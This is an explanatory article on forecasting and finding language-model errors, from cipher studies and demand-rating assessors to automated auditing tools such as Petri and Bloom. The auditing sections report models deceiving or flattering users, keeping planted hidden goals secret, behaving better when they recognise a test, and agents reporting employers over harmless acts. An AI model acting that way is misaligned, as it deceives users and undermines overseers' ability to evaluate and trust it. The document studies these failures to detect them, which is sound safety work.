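The steps are the same, so anyone who can do one can do the other. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text, because people on forums use it to hide puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because a shift of 1 is the simplest example to give and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

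McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 ordinary news sentences in each of the 25 possible shift ciphers, told it the shift and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts it got less than 3% right, including 2% with a shift of 2. Someone who had seen how it did with shifts of 1 and 3 would surely have expected it to do well with a shift of 2.

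When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced a well-known saying. In one case, it wrote "To be or not to be" when the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor. This fits the derivation, since a model that can't tell which message fits the code can only favor common messages. A user would notice a line from Hamlet, but the wrong word "changed" is harder to catch because it makes more sense than the right one.

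One result fits less well: GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that its training data may have contained more text explaining ciphers and less from forums. That is possible, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later added three models. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though still noticeably better on 13, while Gemini 1.0 failed on all of them.

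### Separating probability from difficulty

McCoy and colleagues varied how likely the answer was by altering news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They first replaced some words with unexpected ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of the new sentence, keeping the first and last in place. Shuffling doesn't change the words themselves, so decoding the sentence takes exactly the same letter shifts as before. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

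The statistical tests also controlled for text length and input probability. Trouble with spelling is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words in a separate test.

The researchers also compared common and rare versions of other tasks. GPT-4's results were as follows.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
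| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Put words in alphabetical order | 80% | Put words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, ending words in "-ay" | 39% | End them in "-uv" instead | 13% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on the Internet. Alphabetical sorting is a weaker comparison, because people also find the alphabet harder to use backwards. As a useful check, McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did almost equally well at both (82% and 80%).

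The third prediction, that unlikely inputs would matter less, also held up. McCoy and colleagues found that they had little or no effect on most tasks. The large exception was giving public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out and can only learn from its training data.

McCoy and colleagues point out that people also do better on tasks they have practised and read likely sentences more easily. They suspect that the effects are weaker in people, but they didn't test people on the ciphers, so none of this evidence shows that people differ from the models.

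### Letter by letter

GPT-4 had to answer these questions directly. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, instead told it to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Its accuracy, which had been zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. It got 70% right when the answers were common words such as "mariner", but 26% when they were strings such as "xcbrouw".

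GPT-4 also generally made more errors on harder shifts, meaning those that take more steps per letter. A shift of *k* takes min(k, 26 − k) steps, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, yet accuracy jumped there. This is the clearest evidence that how common a task is affects accuracy separately from how hard it is. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at the same task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

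The training-based account predicts where accuracy will drop, but not whether it will drop by 4 points or 44. If errors on the seven letters are independent, 26% accuracy per word means about 82% per letter, and 70% means about 95%. A difference of about 13 points per letter therefore becomes a 44-point difference per word.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure one of the missing quantities, a model's own preference for some shifts over others. If a model is asked which shift produced a random string of letters, every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Predicting a success rate would still require data on past performance, as do forecasts based on ratings of what each task demands.

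### OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models

Companies now train many models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for right answers. This weakens the case for predicting a model's errors only from its training to predict text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that adding reinforcement learning helped a model learn to tell whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones.

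McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The model did far better than earlier models on rare tasks, and about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. It joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time.

o1's high scores on both versions could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the decoded sentences were unlikely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. On some rare tasks, it also produced much more hidden reasoning to reach the same accuracy.

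The effect of unlikely answers on accuracy had not shrunk. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely, a gap of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training affected o1. That is reasonable, but their prediction was loose. They had thought that training for reasoning might remove the old pattern, but that the pattern might also persist because o1 had probably learned to predict text first. Almost any result between GPT-4's and a perfect score would have fitted this prediction. To predict more precisely, a researcher would need to know how much of each kind of training a model had received, and companies rarely publish that.

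Later reasoning models have nearly solved the easy version of the task. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on all 25 shifts, using seven-letter words from the most likely group. When simply told to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o got 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 94% at its lowest effort setting and 98% at its highest. With scores that high across all shifts, o3-mini can't be failing on most of the rare ones. But the study didn't include unlikely words, which o1 still had trouble with.

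Reasoning also seems to help with other rare ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, which is less common than the Caesar cipher and swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better than both.

### When the model can run code

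A short program decodes any shift cipher perfectly, however strange the message. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it ran code. They argue that this supports their method, because such tasks should be hard for a next-word predictor but not for a program. It does, but it also means that a user can't predict an error without knowing whether the model will run a program.

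Models that can run code don't always do so. On mathematics problems chosen to encourage the use of code, Claude Opus 4 ran code for 99.8% and GPT-5 for 73.7%, according to *From Proof to Program* (2025). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o tended to reason in words where the weaker GPT-3.5 ran code, and as a result made more errors on moderately difficult problems.

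Rare programming languages are a harder test because no single line of code solves the problem. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 programming problems that the best of them solved every time in Python. It then tested them on the same problems in languages that hobbyists designed to be awkward, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) later repeated the test on four of the languages with agents that could edit files and run code any number of times. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 and the number of public projects in each language on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a measure of how common the language is. Python, for comparison, has about 685,000.

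| Language | Projects | Best of five prompting methods | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

These four languages are difficult as well as rare, so rarity may not fully explain the large drop from 100% in Python, even though the drop is in the direction McCoy and colleagues predicted. Among the four, success didn't follow how common the language was. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects. The shift ciphers are much better evidence about frequency because the rare ones are no harder than the common ones.

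The agents' solution fits the account better. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code they needed, so they did most of the work in a language they had seen constantly in training. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Weaker agents gained little from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only four Brainfuck problems, and written advice to use the Python method didn't help it.

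### An irrelevant detail in an economics exam

Ciphers are an unusual use of an LLM, but *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one right answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Each model answered every version five times, both with and without a request to explain.

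The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it. The models' explanations gave little sign of this drop, because the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often with the passage (85% of the time) as without it (86%).

Akimitsu also asked the models, in separate conversations, to rate the difficulty of each original problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The damage was greatest on the problems they rated easiest.

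| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

The loss was 17.6 percentage points on the easiest group and 6.1 on the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't lose answers it never got right. Even without the passage, 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest group had produced no right answers, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out those pairs, the link between rating and damage weakened and fell just short of statistical significance. The passage clearly does harm, but the evidence that it does the most harm on easy-looking problems is tentative.

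Akimitsu's conclusion that reasoning gives no protection also depends on how the loss is measured. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for models with no reasoning mode. The losses in percentage points are similar, but the first group lost 17% of its right answers and the second lost 31%. The second group had only five models, so this isn't strong evidence of protection either.

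The training-based account can explain why an irrelevant passage leads to errors. Textbook problems seldom include facts that the solution doesn't need, so a solution that uses every fact is more likely to appear in text than one that ignores some. This would also explain the errors on the arithmetic problem with the five small kiwis. But this explanation came after the results were known, and McCoy and colleagues did not predict them.

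The account doesn't clearly predict that an irrelevant passage should harm performance most on easy-looking problems, and its simplest reading suggests the opposite. If a model rates a problem as easy because it was trained on many like it, its estimate of which answer fits should be more precise, and the passage should have less effect. One could reply that a familiar problem triggers a standard solution, which the passage then diverts. But the account would then fit either result, so it wouldn't predict which problems are affected most.

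The ratings may not measure familiarity, since they correlated only weakly with whether a model solved the problem (−0.19). A better test would estimate how common each type of problem is in web text, as McCoy and colleagues did for ciphers, and check whether the passage hurts performance more on the common types or the rare ones.

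## Searching for errors made with confidence

A theory about a model's training can predict some errors, such as trouble with rare ciphers, but it would not have predicted that a skin-lesion classifier treated rulers as a sign of cancer. People have to search for blind spots like that, and the usual ways of checking a system's work direct them to the wrong place.

### Why ordinary checks miss confident errors

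Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual way of checking for errors, using the example of a program that looks for cats in photographs. A person checks only the photos that the program is unsure about. This catches *known unknowns*, the errors that a system makes with low confidence, but misses *unknown unknowns*, the errors it makes with high confidence.

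Checking a random sample doesn't help much if the errors that matter are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied a program that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. Suppose that 0.1% do, and that the program is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. It would then miss hate speech on 0.001 × 0.05 of all pages, or one in 20,000. Someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one of these misses, and would come across about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.

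A company may also never learn that its program passed a page of hate speech as harmless unless it looks for such mistakes. Fraudulent credit card charges are different, because customers will eventually report them.

### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to submit web pages that the program would get wrong. Workers earned a cent for the basic task and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. The bonus rose in proportion to the program's confidence, reaching the full 50 cents only when the program gave a wrong answer with close to 100% confidence. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that the program got right with low confidence. Other people judged what the pages really contained.

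The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added instant feedback from the program. Workers then found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the program flagged than hate speech that it missed, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. The researchers therefore created a separate task for each kind of error.

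For comparison, students checked pages sampled evenly across the program's range of confidence. This standard method finds more errors than a purely random sample because it includes more doubtful cases. The researchers also tested a second program, which looked for adult content.

| Program | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

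The program was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. Most of the errors in the sample were near misses.

The percentages in the table make the game look more effective than it is. Workers saw how the program classified a page before submitting it, so they could drop pages the program got right. The 27% excludes those dropped pages, while the 9% includes every page the students read. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the game finds more errors per page read or per dollar spent.

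There is better evidence that the game finds different errors. Attenberg and colleagues trained one model on the workers' cases and another on the students'. The first did well on other cases from the workers, which suggests they had found patterns and not just oddities. But neither model worked well on the other group's cases.

Untrained people can often guess which photographs will fool a classifier, and here they did something similar with web pages. But they had to think of the pages themselves, with only the verdicts to guide them. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) proposes giving workers more help. A program learns simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, and each worker then gets one rule to challenge.

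### Dividing the data and spending a budget

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which cases to check, so people only have to supply the right answers for those cases. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in those pictures, so the classifier may learn nothing else, and will then confidently call a white dog a cat.

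The search begins with every case the classifier has confidently put in one class, such as "cat". In the experiments, this meant confidence above 65%, and the budget was enough to label 20% of these cases. The algorithm doesn't require information about how the classifier works or its training data.

The first step divides the cases into groups that a person can understand. Each candidate group has a description made of simple conditions, such as "white" and "short-haired". The algorithm gives a group a small penalty if its members resemble one another, got similar confidence scores and differ from the members of other groups, and if the description is short. It then repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining cases relative to its penalty, until every case has a group. The reasoning is that a classifier probably treats two cases the same way if they look alike and get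 similar scores, so if one is an error, the other probably is too.

The second step decides which group to check next. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm labels one case from each group, then always picks the group with the highest value of

(share of errors found so far) + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of labels so far and n is the number spent on that group. The second term is large for groups that the algorithm has hardly checked, so it doesn't give up on a group after one disappointing result.

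Suppose the classifier has confidently called 1,000 pictures cats, and the first step has divided them into 100 white chihuahuas, 800 white cats and 100 brown dogs. The first three true labels, one per group, reveal errors on the chihuahua and the brown dog but not on the cat. The table gives each group's score before each of the next seven labels, with ties going to the chihuahuas.

| Label | White chihuahuas | White cats | Brown dogs | Group picked |
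|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 2.48 | White chihuahuas |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.67 | 2.67 | Brown dogs |
| 6 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 2.27 | White chihuahuas |
| 7 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.34 | Brown dogs |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.97 | 2.14 | White chihuahuas |
| 9 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.18 | Brown dogs |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 2.05 | White cats |

The ten labels reveal eight errors, while ten pictures picked at random would contain two on average. The tenth label goes to a white cat, even though the only white cat checked so far was not an error, because one picture is little evidence about a whole group.

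This example leaves out two details. Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract a penalty for each label, which matters when some cases take longer to read. They also give old results less weight as fewer cases remain in a group. If a group had ten pictures left when an error was found and has five left now, that error counts half as much.

In their test with cats and dogs, the search behaved much as in the example. It used few labels on a group of white cats and many on brown dogs, and kept returning to white chihuahuas until there were none left. It also did better than checking the classifier's least confident cases or the pictures least like the training data, even though the the latter method had the advantage of access to the training data.

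These tests suited the method, however. For three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by leaving particular groups out of the training data. The fourth classifier learned from electronics reviews and then judged book reviews. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the search depends on errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. Otherwise, it does no better than searching blindly.

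In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that the search is rewarded for finding similar errors repeatedly. When they tried an ideal version of it on cat and dog pictures, the first five errors looked very similar, and most were tabby cats near a cage. A developer learns little from each additional error of the same kind, and the search may use up its budget before it reaches a second blind spot.

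Bansal and Weld instead reward a search for how much of the data is explained by the errors it finds. Each case contributes its similarity to the nearest error found, multiplied by the classifier's confidence. Suppose there are two blind spots with ten pictures each, the classifier is fully confident about all of them, and similarity is 0.9 within a blind spot and 0.1 between the two. Finding one error gives a total of 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 10. A second error from the same blind spot adds nothing, but one from the other blind spot raises the total to 18. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method would value two errors from the same blind spot as much as one from each.

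### Naming the groups that fail

Simple conditions work poorly for describing X-rays or photographs, where what matters may not correspond to any recorded feature. *Slice discovery* methods look for groups of inputs, or slices, that have something in common and that a model often gets wrong. In one serious example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs relied on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

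*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds slices in three steps. It first uses a model such as CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar numbers, and so do a picture and a phrase that fits it. A clustering algorithm then groups the pictures by these numbers, the right answer and the tested model's answer. Finally, the method finds a phrase whose numbers match each cluster. If a bird detector reports birds that aren't there in a cluster of pictures, the phrase might be "skies without birds".

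To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

Domino also needs a collection of inputs with known right answers. If every patient in the collection has a chest drain, clustering can't reveal that the model fails on patients without one. A person can suggest inputs that nobody has collected yet. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports that groups found by people with a search tool had failure rates two to three times as high as those of groups found by Domino.

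### Writing tests from a list of abilities

Software engineers list what a program should do and write tests for each item, rather than waiting for errors to turn up in a sample. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to language programs with a tool called CheckList. It gives testers a grid with general language abilities on one side and types of test on the other, plus software for producing many test sentences quickly. Someone testing a program that judges whether reviews are positive might pick negation, generate hundreds of sentences like "The food was not good", and count how many the program calls positive.

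In one study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team behind a commercial sentiment analysis program used CheckList and found new bugs, even though they had already tested the program extensively.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave more of the work to a language model. In their system, AdaTest, the model proposes tests, and a person discards the bad ones, sorts the rest and steers the model towards more promising areas. In experiments on eight tasks, people using AdaTest were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as people using existing methods. These figures are based on the number of bugs found, though, and a hundred sentences that all fail because the tested model mishandles "not" may reveal only one failure mode.

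### Language models that search for failures

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the search. One model, which they call the scientist, generates a type of task, writes the instructions and a way to score the answers, and gives the task to the model under test. The scientist discards tasks that resemble earlier ones and records what the other model consistently solves or fails before generating another.

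With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It reversed the order and capitalized the words but did not replace "dog".

Anthropic has built similar tools that look for bad conduct, such as deceiving a user, rather than wrong answers. It released one of them, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores each conversation for traits such as deception and flattery, and passes the most worrying conversations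 to people.

The first trial of Petri used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employers for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and had handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

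*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures one kind of behaviour in detail, whereas Petri explores widely. The tool takes a researcher's description of the behaviour, writes many situations that might provoke it, acts them out and scores each resulting conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

### How often people confirm what the models find

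People agree with most of the findings they check, but they have checked few, and the studies measure different things.

Lu and colleagues asked people online to judge the tasks that GPT-4o had invented for itself, and people considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. An automatic judge's verdicts on whether answers were correct matched people's verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed with the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed.) Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. The judge was somewhat lenient, so it passed wrong answers more often than it failed correct ones.

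Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand for Bloom and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting these two models' mistakes, so an untuned judge may do worse.

Two papers from late 2026 include small checks of this kind. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), models looked for cheating in records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, and people agreed with the verdict in all 15 reports they inspected. That is encouraging, but a judge that is wrong one time in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten audits from each of three judges, deliberately including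 borderline cases. One judge matched the person on only seven. The researchers attribute this mainly to the person misreading the scoring rules, and warn that ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

Human agreement isn't a perfect standard. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes models checking tests for faults. In one test, the official solution silently removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the human experts had not. Judging the models against people's corrections would count such a discovery against them.

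All these checks concern what a search reports, so to learn what it misses, researchers have to hide something for it to find. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic planted ten bad behaviours in test models. An automated agent found seven by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person still had to read. A second agent tried to work out the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

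Gupta and colleagues instead gave models secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, which the ordinary model did just as much.

### What a clean search leaves open

A search that finds seven out of ten planted behaviours is useful, but it gives only weak reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having some bad behaviour, and a search has a 70% chance of finding it if it is there and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 23% chance that the model has the behaviour (0.15/(0.15 + 0.50)). The real figure could be higher, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

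A search also covers only the situations that someone thought to test. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the model under test, they got 2,873 new tasks instead of 1,330. Many were of kinds that GPT-4o hadn't proposed, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echo. GPT-4o hadn't run out of ideas either, as about a fifth of its proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. The choice of model matters even when the situations are fixed. In one Bloom test, a model was instructed to become more and more peppy. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the conversations, but about six points higher when the other models did.

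Lu and colleagues recommend using several searchers that differ from one another. This should help with gaps that come from one model's tendencies, but it would help less with a weakness that the searchers share with the model under test, because a judge that miscounts mugs in a picture can't detect the same mistake in another model's answer.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes attempts to make the test conversations more realistic. In Claude models, these led to a median drop of 47% in how often the model remarked that it was being tested. Nobody knows how often models notice a test without remarking on it. The opportunities for misbehaviour were also harder to spot in the more realistic conversations, and some models missed them, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

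These searches don't measure how common a failure is. In the example with cats and dogs, 80% of the labels revealed errors, although the classifier was wrong about only 20% of the pictures it had confidently called cats. A search is meant to find errors more often than they normally occur, so the 80% is not the classifier's error rate. Petri's scores have the same limitation. Anthropic warns that they mean little in absolute terms because they depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". They are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

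Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs in situations that another model wrote to provoke it. If a model flatters deluded users in 40 of 100 such conversations, its developer knows the problem is real and can work on it. To estimate how many actual users will encounter it, the developer also needs to know how often real conversations resemble those 100.

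## Forecasting success from what a task demands

Developers can search for errors to learn what kinds of mistake a model makes, but not to predict whether it will get the next question right. An average test score doesn't help much either. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 79.8% of the problems on a well-known mathematics exam. Someone who knew only that figure would have to forecast a 79.8% chance of success for every problem, however easy or hard.

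Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, forecast success on individual questions by rating what each one demands. The 2024 study of 32 models, which several of them worked on, gave each question a single difficulty score. In their new method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), an LLM gives each question 18 ratings. The researchers profile a model's abilities from its results at each level. They also train an *assessor*, a separate model that uses the ratings to predict whether the model being tested will answer a new question correctly.

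### Rating a question on 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions, ranging from law-school admission tests to olympiad mathematics, from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, or standard test collections. Of the 18 scales for rating the questions, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and five cover knowledge. The other two cover further sources of difficulty: *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the Internet, and *volume*, which is how long a competent person would need to answer it. Volume matters because ten simple additions marked as a single question take no more skill than one addition, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake.

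Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the top level also covers anything harder. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would include someone who could answer it, which means about 3 people in 1,000 could. At level 4 the groups have 10,000 people, so each step up a level means about a tenth as many people could answer. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, college and graduate school.

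GPT-4o gives the ratings. For each scale, it receives the question and a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. It reasons step by step and then gives a whole number. The paper's 2025 preprint includes the ratings for a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Scale | What it rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in the material | 2 |
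| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | Building new concepts and analogies | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what doesn't | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitoring one's own reasoning | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Social cognition | Modelling other minds | 0 |
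| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | Understanding how objects relate in space | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic and computing | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, biology and so on | 4 |
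| Social sciences | Knowledge of history, literature and so on | 0 |
| Atypicality | How uncommon the question is | 3 |
| Volume | How long it takes | 2 |

According to these ratings, the question mostly tests specialist medical knowledge and needs only a little arithmetic. A 19th number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. It is calculated from the question's format, without a rubric.

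To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their joint ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. But they belonged to the team that designed the scales, so outsiders might read the rubrics differently. In one disagreement, over a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, the researchers rated applied sciences 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4. The researchers presumably counted biology as a natural science.

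### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. The medical question therefore counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. They then calculate the share of questions the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes 50%.

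Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that counted towards its natural sciences ability, which was 4.3. Making 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but would not change the share it got right at each level or its ability. A profile of 18 such abilities therefore depends much less than an average score does on how many hard questions a test contains.

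This helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether LLMs can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model scored 61.8% on the easy half of an olympiad-style test and 13.3% on the hard half. Questions in the easy half were mostly rated around level 3 for the reasoning they demand, and those in the hard half around level 4. These levels are close to the model's ability, where its success rate falls most steeply as demand rises, so a difference of one level has a large effect on its score.

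The top of the profile is less certain because few questions were rated 5 or higher. To compensate, the researchers added an artificial data point to each curve, a score of zero at level 20, and gave it half of the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption.

Across the 15 LLMs, knowledge depended mainly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and arithmetic, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. However, the scores for modelling other minds were based on only about 300 questions.

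### Two ways to make a forecast

The simplest way to forecast success is to compare the model's ability profile with the question's demand ratings. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the model falls two levels short on the second scale.

Turning this idea into a probability is harder. One formula in the paper's supplement converts each ability *a* and demand *d* into a chance of success,

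1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

and combines the results with a geometric mean. In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and their geometric mean is 52%. The formula therefore rates as a coin toss a question that the researchers expect the model to fail, because three strengths make up for one fatal weakness. The best version of the formula, which used a slightly different average, had an AUC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106.

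The assessor did much better, with an AUC of 0.839 and a calibration error of 0.011. For each LLM, the researchers trained a *random forest*, a program that builds many decision trees and averages their forecasts. It doesn't use the profile. One tree might first separate questions with an applied-science rating above 3 from the rest, then divide each group by volume. Its forecast for each of the resulting small groups is the share of questions in that group that the LLM got right. Training takes about four seconds per LLM on a laptop processor.

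### Familiar tasks and new ones

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two that worked from the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict success from the full text. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each LLM whose success it predicted.

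They tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 LLMs, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each cell shows the AUC followed by the calibration error.

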